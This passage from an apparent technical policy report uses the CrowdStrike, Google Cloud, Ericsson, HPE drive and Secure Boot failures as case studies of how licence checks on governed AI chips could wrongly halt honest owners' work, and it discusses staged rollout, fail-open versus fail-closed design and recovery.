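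CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* concludes that nobody could have exploited the flaw to run code or gain extra privileges on a machine. A security team that ranked flaws by their value to an attacker would therefore have put this one near the bottom. Similarly, outside testers who look only for ways to cheat a chip's licence check could overlook a flaw that stops honest owners' chips from working.

### Spread, recovery and cost

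The crashes began at 04:09 UTC on 19 July, according to CrowdStrike's account in Intelligent Tech Channels, a trade magazine. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) gives the date as 18 July because it was still that evening on the US west coast. CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27 UTC, 78 minutes later. Microsoft put the number of affected devices at 8.5 million, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Computers that stayed switched off or offline for those 78 minutes were unaffected. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* explains that Linux and macOS machines were also unaffected because they do not use Channel File 291.

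Withdrawing the file did not fix computers that had already crashed, because the faulty copy was still on their disks. CrowdStrike also added the file to an online list of known bad files, but a computer could get this information only if it stayed up long enough to reach the network, and a machine that crashed during start-up usually didn't. Someone had to start each machine that kept crashing in a repair mode that did not load the driver, delete the file and restart.

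Disk encryption slowed repairs further. Many organisations use BitLocker, a Windows feature that encrypts the disk so that a thief cannot read it. Opening an encrypted disk in repair mode can require a recovery key, a 48-digit number specific to that machine. A technician at an airport gate had to obtain the key before doing anything else, and an organisation that kept its keys on a crashed Windows server had to repair the server first. TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers* describes Microsoft sending hundreds of engineers to help while it worked with CrowdStrike on an automated fix.

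CrowdStrike reported that by 5 p.m. Pacific time on 29 July, nearly eleven days after the release, the number of Windows sensors online was about 99% of its level before the update. That number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so recovery looked almost complete. However, the count includes sensors that never crashed. If the affected machines were a small part of the total, many of them could still have been down.

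The insurance and risk-modelling firm Parametrix produced the most widely quoted estimate of the cost in *CrowdStrike’s Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024), which put losses at $5.4 billion for Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft. The Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption* explains that this figure covers lost revenue and extra expenses, including $1.94 billion in healthcare, $1.15 billion in finance and $0.86 billion for airlines. About a quarter of the companies were disrupted and lost an average of $43.6 million each, according to Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024).

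Losses varied widely around the average. Claims Journal's *Fortune 500’s Insured Losses for CrowdStrike Could Reach $1 Billion* (2024) gives Parametrix's range of losses as $6 million for a manufacturing company to $143 million for an airline. The same faulty file cost an airline more than twenty times as much as a manufacturer. The cost of wrongly stopping an AI chip would also depend heavily on the work it interrupted.

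Parametrix published these model results five days after the outage, before companies had finished their repairs or their accounts. The results cover only large US companies, while the 8.5 million machines were spread around the world, so dividing the estimated losses by the number of machines would not give a cost per machine.

The affected companies bore most of the loss themselves. Parametrix expected cyber insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of it, because large companies agree to bear the first part of any loss and their policies have low limits. CIO Dive reported that CyberCube, another risk-modelling firm, estimated insured losses of $400 million to $1.5 billion across the cyber insurance market. Gorelick (2024) reported in Bloomberg that the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter also expected insurers to pay for only a small part of the damage. Some claims took years to settle. Insurance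 Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026) describes a lawsuit that United filed over a $5 million share of its losses, after seven other insurers had paid their shares.

### What CrowdStrike and Microsoft changed

CrowdStrike corrected the specific fault within weeks. It changed the build tools to compare the two counts, sent the length check to customers using version 7.11 or later, and planned to deploy a corrected validator by 19 August. It also hired two outside firms to review the sensor's code.

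The more general remedy was staged rollout. CrowdStrike now sends each new rule to a small test group, then to successively larger groups, which it calls rings. It pauses at each ring to check for crashes or false detections, and withdraws the rule if it finds any. This would have worked well in July 2024 because the faulty rule crashed machines soon after it arrived. If the first ring had held 1% of the affected machines, and CrowdStrike had noticed the crashes before going further, about 85,000 computers would have failed instead of 8.5 million.

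Customers also gained more control over when and where new rules take effect. A hospital, for example, can now wait until others have tried a rule before applying it. Waiting delays protection against new attacks, though, and rules were sent as data to provide that protection quickly.

Microsoft's response has taken longer. It met security companies in September 2024 to discuss how their products could do more outside the kernel. The result, the Windows endpoint security platform, became generally available on Windows 11 on 17 November 2026, according to Microsoft's *What's next*. Security products can use it to watch files, processes and system settings and to block suspicious actions from user mode, where ordinary programs run and a crash need not bring down the operating system.

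Security vendors are only beginning to adopt the platform. Bitdefender and Sophos plan to release products that use it before the end of 2026, and CrowdStrike expects to add it to Falcon in the first quarter of 2027. Alex Ionescu, CrowdStrike's chief technology innovation officer, describes it as a way to "augment the kernel-level protection" that customers already have, which suggests that the kernel driver will stay. A product that can block actions can still block something essential by mistake when it runs in user mode, so Microsoft has included recovery mechanisms for cases where a security product or one of its rules disrupts start-up.

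CrowdStrike has won most of the resulting lawsuits. A federal court dismissed a shareholders' class action in January 2026, and the judgment is now final, according to CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies*. CrowdStrike also announced that a district court ruled against airline passengers in June 2025, holding that the federal Airline Deregulation Act overrides state-law claims about airline services. An appeals court upheld that decision on 20 May 2026. The passengers then asked the full appeals court to review the decision (Chiem, 2026, *Flyers Ask Full 5th Circ. To Rehear CrowdStrike IT Outage Suit*).

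The most important remaining case is Delta Air Lines' suit in Georgia, whose claims include gross negligence and breach of contract. A judge dismissed part of it in May 2025 and let the rest proceed. In its filing for the quarter ended 30 April 2026, CrowdStrike reported that the two sides were still gathering evidence and that it was also answering requests for information from the US Department of Justice and the Securities and Exchange Commission. The US government has ended its investigation of Delta's own disruption, according to iTnews' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown*.

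In its filings, CrowdStrike reported incident expenses of $60.1 million, $117.7 million and $18.1 million in successive reporting periods up to April 2026, after insurance. The total of $195.9 million is less than 4% of the losses Parametrix estimated for the Fortune 500 alone, although it excludes the special terms CrowdStrike offered customers and any sales it lost. A chip maker or licence issuer might also escape most of the cost of its mistakes, and so have less reason to pay for careful testing, unless contracts or legislation made it liable.

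### Similar risks on AI chips

The CrowdStrike outage is useful for working out how a similar fault could reach an AI chip and what would limit the damage, but one outage cannot show how often governance code would fail. TechTarget reported that David Weston of Microsoft called such incidents "infrequent", but he gave no figure there.

The licence check in Petrie's firmware design and the guarantee processor in flexHEG can each stop everything that depends on it, the same power that made Falcon's mistake so damaging. Microsoft's remedy of moving code out of the kernel has only limited use here. Falcon can do much of its job, which is detecting attacks, without being able to crash the computer, but a licence check must be able to stop the chip wherever the check runs.

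Governance rules would also arrive as data. Suppose a licence format includes a field for the chip's permitted location, and for the first year the regulator sets it to "anywhere". The firmware accepts every licence, and the code that compares locations never runs outside the laboratory. When the regulator first enters a real location, thousands of chips run that code for the first time. If it contains a mistake, they may reject a valid licence or crash while reading it. The regulator's signature would not prevent this, because a signature shows who issued a file, not whether the chip can handle it. Channel File 291 caused the July 2024 outage even though it was a genuine CrowdStrike file.

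Certifying the firmware would not remove this risk either. Microsoft's certification programme tested each version of the Falcon sensor with the channel files current at the time, so it couldn't cover rules that CrowdStrike wrote later. A government laboratory that approved a chip's firmware would likewise be unable to test licences issued later. It could still ask the manufacturer to test every field with realistic values, as CrowdStrike now does, and to show that malformed files cannot crash the firmware.

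This risk varies with the design. Petrie's basic licence has only three fields, in a format the regulator would rarely need to change, so engineers could test it thoroughly. Rules for recognising forbidden workloads are much more like Falcon's detection rules, because they match patterns in complicated activity and would need revising as developers changed their methods. A flexHEG device with such rules would be more exposed to a CrowdStrike-style failure than a chip that only counts down an allowance.

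Simultaneous delivery is easier to avoid with licences than with malware detection. CrowdStrike has to update its customers' software before attackers reach them, while an issuer can send routine licences weeks ahead and stagger them. But identical chips that begin a job together will use up their allowances at about the same time, and if their next licences share a fault, they will stop together. An operator could guard against this by loading the new licence on a few chips before the others run out.

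Staged rollout would therefore help, but it has to go more slowly than at CrowdStrike, because a bug in the renewal process may not appear until the first renewal. With Petrie's example licence, which lasts six or seven days of continuous use, each ring would need to run for at least a week before the manufacturer started the next, and four rings would take a month. A fault triggered by a particular calendar date could still pass through every ring unnoticed and then stop all the chips on the same day.

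A regulator might not want to wait a month if an update closed a loophole that smugglers were already using. For the same reason, it could not let owners postpone updates indefinitely, as CrowdStrike's customers may now prefer to do. The three-month update interval that Petrie and colleagues suggest for flexHEG leaves time for a staged release if the manufacturer finishes well before the deadline and the regulator extends the deadline when something goes wrong.

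Linux and macOS machines kept running during the July 2024 outage because they did not use the faulty file, so a company with a mixture of systems could continue some of its work. A similar mistake would do more damage in a cluster of thousands of identical AI chips with the same firmware, because no unaffected chips would be left to continue the work. An operator could keep part of the cluster on an older release, but only if the rules allow both versions and the chips can still work together.

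### Recovery in a data centre

Data centres are better equipped to recover from such an outage than the offices and airports hit in July 2024. Most servers have a management controller, a separate processor with its own network connection. Administrators can use it to restart a server or reinstall its operating system remotely, even when the main system will not start, and can automate the work across thousands of machines. (Attackers have exploited flaws in the firmware of these controllers.) A data centre also has trained staff on site or on call, whereas an airline has to find someone to visit each check-in desk.

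Recovery would also be easier because an AI chip is normally a separate component in a server that has its own main processor, so the server can keep running after the chip stops. Falcon, by contrast, crashed the operating system that would have downloaded the fix. If the only problem were a batch of bad licences, chips with Petrie's firmware could still accept replacements, which administrators could load by script, perhaps within hours.

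Designers could go further and put the licence check on an isolated processor. If the check crashed, that processor could restart without disturbing the calculations on the main chip, and a short grace period would let the work continue during the restart. Isolation helps less if the chip has to stop whenever it loses contact with the check, as it would in flexHEG.

Owners of governed chips would have less freedom to make their own repairs. In July 2024, anyone with administrator access to a crashed computer could delete the faulty file without asking CrowdStrike. A governance stack is partly meant to prevent this kind of repair, because an owner who can remove a faulty rule can also remove a working one. Data centre staff could do little, even with their management tools, until the issuer or manufacturer signed a correction. A regulator that wanted the system to recover quickly would need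 people available at all hours to approve emergency licences, and a way to tell a real fault from one an owner had faked.

Broken firmware would be harder to repair than CrowdStrike's bad file. The driver had not changed on 19 July, so deleting the file returned the computer to a state that had worked the day before. After a faulty firmware release, rollback protection may prevent chips from returning to the previous version. The chips would then be idle until the manufacturer wrote and tested a new one, and rushing the tests would risk a second failure.

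Manufacturers could reduce this risk by waiting to advance the rollback counter until a new release had run successfully for several weeks. For a routine update, the delay would weaken enforcement little, since the previous version would also contain a licence check. It would weaken enforcement more when the update closed a security hole or introduced licensing for the first time, because a dishonest owner could go back to the older version during those weeks.

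A corrected release cannot fix a chip that crashes before loading it. A small recovery program in permanent memory, separate from the main firmware, could accept a signed replacement and would rarely need to change. Without such a program, technicians might have to remove each board and rewrite its memory with special equipment, and a sealed enclosure like flexHEG's would treat that as tampering.

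## The Google Cloud outages of 2020 and 2025

Two outages at Google involved systems closer to metering and licensing than CrowdStrike's intruder-detection product was. These systems counted use or checked permission, and when they failed they turned away customers who had done nothing wrong. In December 2020, a system that allots storage misread how much Google's login service was using, and people could not sign in to Gmail, YouTube and other products for 47 minutes. In June 2025, the software that checks requests to Google Cloud, which rents out computing, crashed around the world. Both faults involved quotas, which limit how much of a resource a customer or program may use and so resemble the allowance in a chip licence.

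### How a reading of zero stopped sign-ins

Google's User ID Service holds an identifier for every account and handles the credentials that keep people signed in. It stores this information in a database spread across many machines, one of which, the leader, writes the changes.

In October 2020 Google registered its login service with a new system for managing storage quotas. According to the company's explanation, quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Google blames last week's outage on Google User ID Service error* (2020), parts of the old quota system were still in place and reported the service's usage as zero. Google had safety checks to prevent unintended quota changes, but none covered a single service reporting no load.

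On 14 December the new system cut the service's storage quota, and the leader could no longer write to the database. The stored records soon went out of date. The User ID Service rejects outdated data for security reasons, since an old record might, for example, still show access that someone has since withdrawn. It therefore could not recognise any users. The Interface's *Here is what caused the Google outage last week* (2020) cites Google as saying that the failure lasted from 03:46 to 04:33 Pacific time and that account lookups failed for all users.

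The cut came weeks after the mistake because Google allowed a grace period before enforcing quotas. Google gave only the month of the change, so the wrong reading could have gone unnoticed for 44 to 74 days. A grace period is meant to give people time to find an error before it does harm, but it works only if someone is warned that a cut is coming. Without a warning, engineers who watched the login service after the October change would have seen it running normally. A grace period can also keep a staged rollout from catching an error, because every stage looks healthy if the grace period lasts longer than the trial at each stage.

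Google recovered by turning the quota system off. GitLab's *2020-12-14 Google services are intermittently available* (2020) combines Google's timeline with that of GitLab, a company that hosts software projects and was a Google customer:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:43 | The quota falls and the database stops accepting changes |
| 12:08 | Google's engineers identify the cause and a possible fix |
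| 12:22 | They turn off quota enforcement in one data centre |
| 12:27 | They turn it off in all the others |
| 12:33 | Error rates return to normal |

The effect on customers depended on how they used Google's services. About 15% of requests to Google Cloud Storage were affected, but GitLab was affected much more because almost all its requests needed authentication. It had no fallback, and its staff could not open a support ticket because the ticket system required a working Google login. An operator whose chip had stopped would likewise need a way to contact the licence issuer that did not depend on the licensing system.

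### The same chain on a chip

In December 2020 a bad meter reading led to a bad allowance, and the bad allowance led to a halt. A licensed chip could stop in the same way:

| Layer | Google's login service | A licensed AI chip |
|---|---|---|
| Metering | Leftover software reports the service's usage as zero | A reporting fault makes a busy chip look idle |
| Allowance | The quota system cuts the service's storage | The issuer withholds the next licence |
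| Halt | The database cannot save changes, and the service rejects its outdated records | The chip uses up its current licence and stops |

The middle row is plausible because Petrie suggests that regulators demand proof of use before sending more licences. A chip that wrongly reports no use looks just like one whose owner is saving up licences. The fault would have to affect the report and not the countdown on the chip, because a chip with a stuck countdown would never use up its licence. Similarly, Google's login service was working properly, and only the figure for its usage was wrong.

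Apart from the gap in the safety checks, everything after the first mistake worked as designed. The quota system reduced the storage of a service that appeared to need none, and the login service rejected data it could not rely on. Testing each system separately might well have found no faults, which fits the claim by Abelson and colleagues that features which work individually can fail when combined.

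Google could guard against a repeat by treating any reading of zero as a mistake, because its login service is never idle. A licence issuer would find zero harder to interpret, because the chip might be in storage, the meter might be broken, or the owner might be hiding what the chip had done. The issuer could renew the licence while it investigated. With Petrie's example licence, mistakenly renewing it for a dishonest owner would allow six or seven more days of computing, which may be acceptable to avoid interrupting an honest owner's work.

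Meters can also overcount. OpenAI reported on its status page that its billing system had deducted some charges twice over about twelve hours. Some prepaid customers appeared to have negative balances, so the system refused their requests for exceeding their quota. OpenAI fixed this by correcting the balances in its own records. If a chip counted every clock cycle twice, it would stop halfway through its licence. The issuer could send another licence, but in Petrie's design each one permanently uses up a fuse, so the error would shorten the chip's licensed life even after someone had fixed the meter.

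Having more than one device check a reading is a common defence against errors, but it can fail when the devices share sensors and logic. This happened during a power failure at a Google data centre near London on 20 October 2026. Google Cloud (2026) reported that one of the site's two main power feeds failed while the other was disconnected for repairs. Sensors on the disconnected feed still detected voltage because they were on the supply side of the open circuit breaker. The controller therefore registered the site as powered and did not start the generators. A standby controller ran the same logic and used the same sensors, so it did not correct the error. When staff tried to transfer the load remotely, the controller blocked them because of the same reading. The batteries ran out, and although standby power returned in under an hour, the main disruption lasted 6 hours and 8 minutes.

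Petrie's proposal to compare several meter readings on a chip has the same weakness if the readings share a sensor or a clock. The blocked transfer matters more for wrongful stops, because a licence issuer's staff may be unable to restart the chips if they can override a bad reading only through software that relies on that reading.

### The blank fields of June 2025

Google Cloud customers send requests through programming interfaces, for instance to create a server or read a file. A program called Service Control checks whether each request complies with policy and is within the customer's quota. Google's full incident report, which a customer reproduced in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), explains how this program failed.

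On 29 May 2025 Google added code to Service Control for a new kind of quota check. It introduced the code one region at a time, but the code never ran during the rollout because no existing policy used the new check. CrowdStrike's unused 21st field had gone unnoticed in much the same way. Google's code also lacked error handling, which would have let the program reject a bad record and continue, and a feature flag, a setting that would have let engineers enable the check for Google's own projects first and then for customers region by region.

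At about 10:45 Pacific time on 12 June, a policy change with unintended blank fields entered the database. Google had released the faulty Service Control code gradually, but the database copied the new record around the world within seconds because quotas apply across all of Google Cloud. Service Control tried to use the missing information and crashed, then crashed again each time it restarted and read the same record.

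Engineers found the cause within ten minutes. Google had released the code with an emergency switch, which it calls a red button, to disable the new check. The switch was ready about 25 minutes after the outage began and in place everywhere within 40 minutes. Smaller regions began to recover first.

In us-central1, one of the larger regions, the restart caused a second failure. Many copies of Service Control came back together and overloaded the database they all needed to read. Programs usually retry when they get no answer. If thousands of them wait the same length of time before retrying, their requests keep arriving together and the database stays overloaded. Google warns in its book on secure and reliable systems that failed operations use up computing resources and that aggressive retries multiply the waste, sometimes until other systems fail too.

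The standard solution, called randomised exponential backoff, is for each program to wait longer after every failure and add a random delay, so that the requests spread out. Google Cloud recommends it to customers on its *Troubleshooting* page, but Service Control did not have it. Engineers had to limit the number of restarts and send some of the traffic to other databases, and us-central1 took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover.

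In a short report the next day, Google (2025) said the whole incident lasted three hours. Some products took longer to recover. According to the updates collected in Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025), the last was Vertex AI Online Prediction, which runs AI models for customers. It returned to normal at 18:18, about seven and a half hours after the outage began. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* lists OpenAI, Shopify and Mailchimp among the companies affected. Google's first notice to customers came about an hour late because the outage had also disabled its system for publishing notices.

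Rented servers that were already running were unaffected, according to Google's short report. Offline licences would offer similar protection. If each chip held one of Petrie's example licences, with no spare, and the expiry times were evenly spread, a three-hour outage at the issuer would stop about 2% of the chips. If each chip also had a spare licence, none would stop.

Restarting could be much harder if an outage lasted long enough for every licence to run out. The firmware design needs only one signature per chip, but Petrie's embedded design needs one for every security block, so the million chips in Petrie's example would need a billion signatures before all of them could work again. An issuer with only enough capacity for the normal two licences per block per day would take twelve hours to produce them.

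The order of the signatures would also affect the wait, because each chip has to wait until its last block is signed. If the issuer answered requests in random order, almost every chip would wait nearly the full twelve hours. If it finished one chip before starting the next, the first chips would start almost immediately and the average wait would be about six hours. Repeated requests from waiting chips could lengthen the wait in either case, as repeated requests did in us-central1.

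### Failing open as a remedy

After the 2025 outage, Google promised to divide Service Control into isolated parts that fail open, so requests can still go through when a check breaks. It also promised to roll out policy data gradually, put new code behind feature flags and add randomised backoff where it was missing. A licence issuer could adopt most of these measures but would find it harder to fail open.

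For a quota or billing check, failing open does little harm. If the check is down for three hours, some customers will use more than their limit. Google owns the servers, so it may be able to work out the extra use from other records and bill for it later, or it can accept the loss. Customers also have little opportunity to break the check deliberately, because it runs on Google's machines.

When outside programs use Service Control to allocate quota, Google's documentation on pkg.go.dev also requires them to fail open if they receive certain server errors. Google may send these errors deliberately to discourage developers from building programs that cannot work without the quota service. However, its general troubleshooting page allows a server that cannot reach Service Control to fail either open or closed.

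A licence issuer cannot remove the chip's dependence on licences, because the rule is enforced through that dependence. It could still borrow the idea of deliberate errors for a drill, for example by warning operators and then delaying renewals for a day, to test whether their stored licences and procedures would get them through a real outage.

Google does not want every check to fail open. IT World Canada lists the changes it planned after December 2020, which included slowing down global quota changes, making the login database handle failed writes better, and limiting the damage to other products when the login service fails. None of them would make the service accept outdated records. Accepting them might have kept people signed in that day, but it could also have admitted someone who no longer had permission. As well as counting, Service Control helps to ensure that each request is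 authorised. In its promise, Google does not specify which checks will fail open, and a stranger could get in if the authorisation check did.

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder included "fail-safe defaults" among their design principles for computer security in 1975, and security designers have generally taken this to mean denying access when in doubt. Massacci argues in *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle for building security* that this rule may no longer be enough now that computers control cars and planes, where refusing a command can be dangerous. A stopped AI chip is not usually dangerous in that way, but its owner still suffers a loss that the rule does not account for.

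Licence checks are designed to fail closed, blocking the chip when the check breaks, because some people break checks on purpose. Those are the people a licence is meant to bind. If the check failed open, someone might escape the licence by feeding the chip a damaged file that crashed the check, or by disturbing the power supply at the right moment. Suppose a check breaks by accident on one day in a thousand. Failing open saves an honest owner one day of lost work, but it lets an owner who has learned to break the check run unlicensed on all thousand. Stored licences and short grace periods can reduce this conflict but not remove it.

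Google's method of recovery may be more useful to a licence issuer than its promise to fail open. In both outages, engineers decided to switch off a check they knew was faulty. A chip's owner cannot trigger that decision just by breaking the check on one chip. A licence issuer could similarly sign emergency licences after confirming a fault, preferably with a separate key and on separate machines in case the usual ones had caused the fault.

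Emergency licences would take effect more slowly than Google's switches, which only had to reach the company's own servers, because operators would have to load the licences onto chips that might have no network connection. Google's book advises against putting critical points of failure in equipment outside the designer's direct control, because corrections reach it slowly. A licence check on a customer's chip would be such a point of failure.

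The issuer would also have to limit who could use an emergency licence. One that worked on every chip would also unlock smuggled chips, and the issuer could not recall it from a chip that was offline. Petrie's licences each name one chip, so the issuer could sign emergency versions only for chips with known and approved owners. These would help if the fault were in the issuer's records or servers, but not if the licence check itself had crashed.

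## Equipment stopped by expired certificates and faulty counters

The CrowdStrike and Google outages each began after a change, but equipment can also stop without one, because a date passes or a counter reaches its limit. Chip licensing would use this effect deliberately, so its closest precedents are products that stopped this way by mistake.

### An expired certificate in mobile networks

A certificate is a signed file that links a public key to its owner and gives the dates between which it is valid. Ericsson, the Swedish network-equipment maker, had supplied mobile operators with software that manages phones' connections as they move around the network. On 6 December 2018, a certificate in that software expired, causing the software to fail.

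The British operator O2 lost its mobile data service at 04:30. The regulator Ofcom found in *O2 network outage* (2019) that the disruption lasted almost 23 hours and affected all 25 million of O2's direct customers, plus customers of other brands on its network. SoftBank's 4G service in Japan failed nine minutes after O2's, at 13:39 local time, and returned at 18:04, according to SoftBank's *Apology for Mobile Communication Service Troubles* (2018). The fuller text in TelecomTV's *Apology for mobile communication service troubles* adds that every Ericsson packet switch in SoftBank's Tokyo and Osaka centres malfunctioned, and that traffic surging onto the older 3G network caused further trouble.

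The same day, Ericsson blamed an expired certificate in two versions of the software (*Update on software issue impacting certain customers*, 2018). Customers in a reported 11 countries had problems (TelecomTV, *Ericsson apologises for software fault that brought down cellular networks*). The Australian operator Telstra also used Ericsson equipment but told reporters that the fault had not affected it (iTnews, *Expired Ericsson cert causes UK and Japan mega outages*).

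Ericsson could have foreseen the failure, because the certificate contained its expiry date. O2 could not have, because Ericsson had hardcoded the certificate into the software without telling O2 that this might be a risk, and O2's acceptance tests covered other kinds of fault. Ofcom concluded that O2 could not feasibly have done more beforehand and had not broken its legal obligations.

The software failed closed, but engineers didn't need a valid certificate to repair it. They could replace it by hand once they knew what was wrong. At O2 that took about 12 hours, even though the incident team started work within 20 minutes. The company then restored service in stages to avoid overloading the network.

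An AI chip could fail in the same way if its licence check depended on a certificate in its firmware with an expiry date. Every chip with that firmware could stop at the same moment, wherever it was. Stored licences would be useless because the chips could no longer check them.

VMware had made a similar mistake ten years earlier. On 12 August 2008, a new release of its ESX software, which runs many virtual computers on one server, could no longer start them because the developers had left in a time limit meant for a test version. Virtual computers that were already running carried on, and administrators could start the others by setting the server's clock back until VMware issued a patch. Customers had no warning, but VMware could have found the fault by testing the release with the clock set forward. If a chip licence expired on a calendar date, the chip would have to block the administrators'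 workaround, because a dishonest owner could set the clock back to revive an old licence.

Mozilla's Firefox browser used a certificate to check add-ons, the small programs that extend it. In May 2019 Mozilla let that certificate expire, and Firefox disabled almost all add-ons but otherwise kept working. Firefox rechecked signatures about once a day, so the add-ons stopped working over many hours instead of all at once. Mozilla sent a new certificate through a channel it normally used for experiments. Users who had turned that channel off, often for privacy, had to wait for a new version of the browser.

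### Drives that failed at 32,768 hours

In November 2019 HPE, a maker of servers and storage equipment, warned customers that some of its solid-state drives would fail after 32,768 hours of use. StorageNewsletter's *HPE Firmware to Fix SSD Failure* (2019) reproduces the bulletin, which urged customers to install new firmware immediately. According to HPE's repair guide, a drive that is always on reaches the limit after 3 years, 270 days and 8 hours.

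Judging by the number, the fault was probably an overflow, which happens when a count passes the largest value the computer can store for it. Computers store whole numbers in a fixed number of bits, each of which is 0 or 1. Sixteen bits have 2<sup>16</sup>, or 65,536, possible patterns. If the programmer allows for negative numbers, half the patterns represent those, and the largest positive number is 32,767, or 0111111111111111 in binary. Adding one gives 1000000000000000, which the computer reads as −32,768.

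A drive that counted its hours this way would work normally for 32,767 hours and then record a negative age. If its firmware used the age in a calculation that assumed a positive number, the drive might crash. It would also have saved the negative number, so it might crash again each time it started.

Such a crash would fit what happened to the drives. StorageReview's *HPE Announces Critical Firmware Update for Specific SAS SSDs* reports that neither the drive nor its data could be recovered after the failure, so the repair worked only if customers installed it beforehand. The drives failed closed permanently, and installing the repair required the function that had stopped.

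HPE also expected drives that entered service together to fail at about the same time. A set installed on the same day could all reach the limit within an hour of one another. Operators usually protect data by spreading copies or recovery information across several drives, which works when the drives fail independently. Customers could not have found the fault by watching for signs of wear. The drives' manufacturer discovered it and told HPE, which then sent automatic warnings to customers who used its monitoring service.

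HPE later announced two more faults of this type, which it described as unrelated to the first. One made drives fail at 40,000 hours, as StorageNewsletter reported in *Some SAS SSDs From HPE and Other Companies* (2020). The other could make data inaccessible at 70,000 hours, according to an advisory copied by BugZero. Neither number is close to a power of two, so a simple overflow of the hour count doesn't explain either fault. Checking that every counter is large enough would not have caught all three faults, but running the firmware with the hour count set forward might have.

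A usage meter on an AI chip would need a much larger counter than a drive does, because it counts faster. How long a counter lasts depends on what it counts and how many bits it has:

| What the meter counts | Bits, allowing for negative numbers | Time until overflow |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | 16 | 3 years and 270 days |
| Clock cycles, at 2 gigahertz | 32 | 1.1 seconds |
| Clock cycles, at 2 gigahertz | 64 | 146 years |
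| Arithmetic operations, at 10<sup>15</sup> a second | 64 | 2.6 hours |

Engineers would notice a counter that overflowed after a second. The 64-bit counter in the last row is more dangerous because a short test would not reach its limit, and 64 bits is enough for almost everything else a programmer counts.

An overflow can also shorten a licence without causing a crash. Petrie's example licence allows 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles, which needs at least 50 bits. Suppose one part of the firmware copies that number into a 48-bit counter and drops the bits that don't fit. The chip would receive only about 1.56 × 10<sup>14</sup> cycles, and at 2 gigahertz it would stop after 21.6 hours instead of 5.8 days. Tests that used only one-day licences would miss the fault, because those licences fit into 48 bits.

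The same kind of error can help a dishonest owner. A meter that counts down may subtract several cycles at once and go past zero. If it cannot represent negative numbers, it jumps to its highest value. A 64-bit counter of clock cycles would then allow 292 more years of computing at 2 gigahertz. The owner would probably not report this error, though they would complain if the chip stopped early.

### The Secure Boot replacement of 2026

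Microsoft had years to prepare for the expiry of its original Secure Boot certificates. Secure Boot is the version of secure boot used on Windows computers and many Linux machines, including servers. All Windows devices made since the feature appeared in Windows 8 have carried the same set of Microsoft certificates, as Microsoft (2025) explained in its guide to the change. They expired on three dates in 2026:

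| Certificate from 2011 | Expiry date | What its key signs |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Corporation KEK CA | 24 June | Changes to the lists of trusted and banned start-up software |
| Microsoft UEFI CA | 27 June | Start-up software from other companies, and the firmware on add-in cards |
| Microsoft Windows Production PCA | 19 October | The program that loads Windows |

Microsoft created replacement certificates in 2023. Most computers would receive them through Windows Update, but some first needed new firmware from the manufacturer. Microsoft's *Updates and announcements* (2026) describes a gradual rollout that began in January 2026 with devices the company was highly confident could accept the change. Microsoft published its guide for servers in February, four months before the first expiry date.

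Steve (2026), a developer of the Linux distribution Debian, cites a rule of thumb that replacement should start halfway through a certificate's life. By that rule, Microsoft should have started replacing its certificates for start-up software around the end of 2018. It did not start signing other companies' start-up software with the new key until October 2025. By May 2026, before any of the old certificates had expired, some new computers trusted only the new ones and rejected older Linux releases.

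#### What expiry did

Computers that missed the certificate replacement still start and install ordinary Windows updates, but they cannot receive new protections for the start-up process, according to Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026). These protections include updates that block newly discovered malicious or vulnerable boot software. Maldonado (2026), in *Los certificados Secure Boot de Windows caducan y la seguridad se resiente*, reported the same situation in late October, after the last certificate had expired.

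Ericsson's software stopped working when its certificate expired, but Secure Boot kept working because the firmware normally ignores the expiry date. The developer Richard Weinberger explains that the Secure Boot specification does not require a date check because a computer must be able to start even when its clock battery is dead. Some manufacturers may have added a check. Without one, expiry only stops Microsoft from signing anything new with the old key. Secure Boot fails open in this respect, and security declines gradually as new threats appear.

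Late repairs were possible for the same reason. Microsoft said the existing ways of installing the new certificates would keep working after the expiry date, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft Clarifies June 2026 Secure Boot Deadline as Certificate Expiration Nears*. An owner who missed the deadline therefore did not need a valid old certificate to install a new one.

#### What replacement did

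Attempts to install the new certificates caused more immediate trouble than expiry did. In April 2026 HP released firmware updates that left some business computers asking for a BitLocker recovery key at every restart. Windows Latest's *HP confirms premium laptops are stuck in BitLocker recovery loops* (2026) explains that a security chip measures the computer's start-up configuration and releases the disk's encryption key only if the measurements match earlier ones. The firmware update changed the measurements. Entering the recovery key normally makes the computer accept the new ones, but on these machines the certificate change never finished, so the mismatch returned each time. Some HP workstations froze before they could ask for the key.

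Problems continued after the first certificates had expired. At a question-and-answer session on 15 July, an administrator of more than 7,000 HP laptops reported that the recovery loop persisted with the latest firmware, according to Windows Latest's *Microsoft and OEMs couldn't fix all Secure Boot errors* (2026). Returning to the previous firmware fixed the problem on one model, but rollback protection could prevent that on a governed chip. Another administrator reported that about 700 HP laptops would not accept one of the new certificates. These reports came from people looking for help, so they do not show how common the failures were. Microsoft (2026) maintained that the vast majority of PCs received the certificates automatically, and it paused the change on models with known faults.

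Some computers cannot complete the change at all. A Microsoft employee wrote on the company's event page that this depends on what the firmware can do, not on the device's age. One user at the July session said HP had dropped some older models because their memory had no room for the new certificates. A chip maker could avoid this by reserving space for future keys.

The Linux vendor Red Hat warns that replacing certificates also changes a measurement used in remote attestation. If a regulator checked each chip's report against a list of approved measurements, a chip might fail because its owner had installed a required update. The regulator would need to add the new measurement to the list before owners began updating.

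In 2027, Microsoft must also replace certificates that Windows Update itself uses. Microsoft's *Prepare for Windows Update certificate rotation in 2027* gives expiry dates of 17 May and 19 June. Supported computers that have not installed the necessary update by then will lose access to Windows Update, which would normally deliver it. Their owners can still download the update from a separate catalogue or distribute it with their own management tools.

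### Design rules for expiring licences

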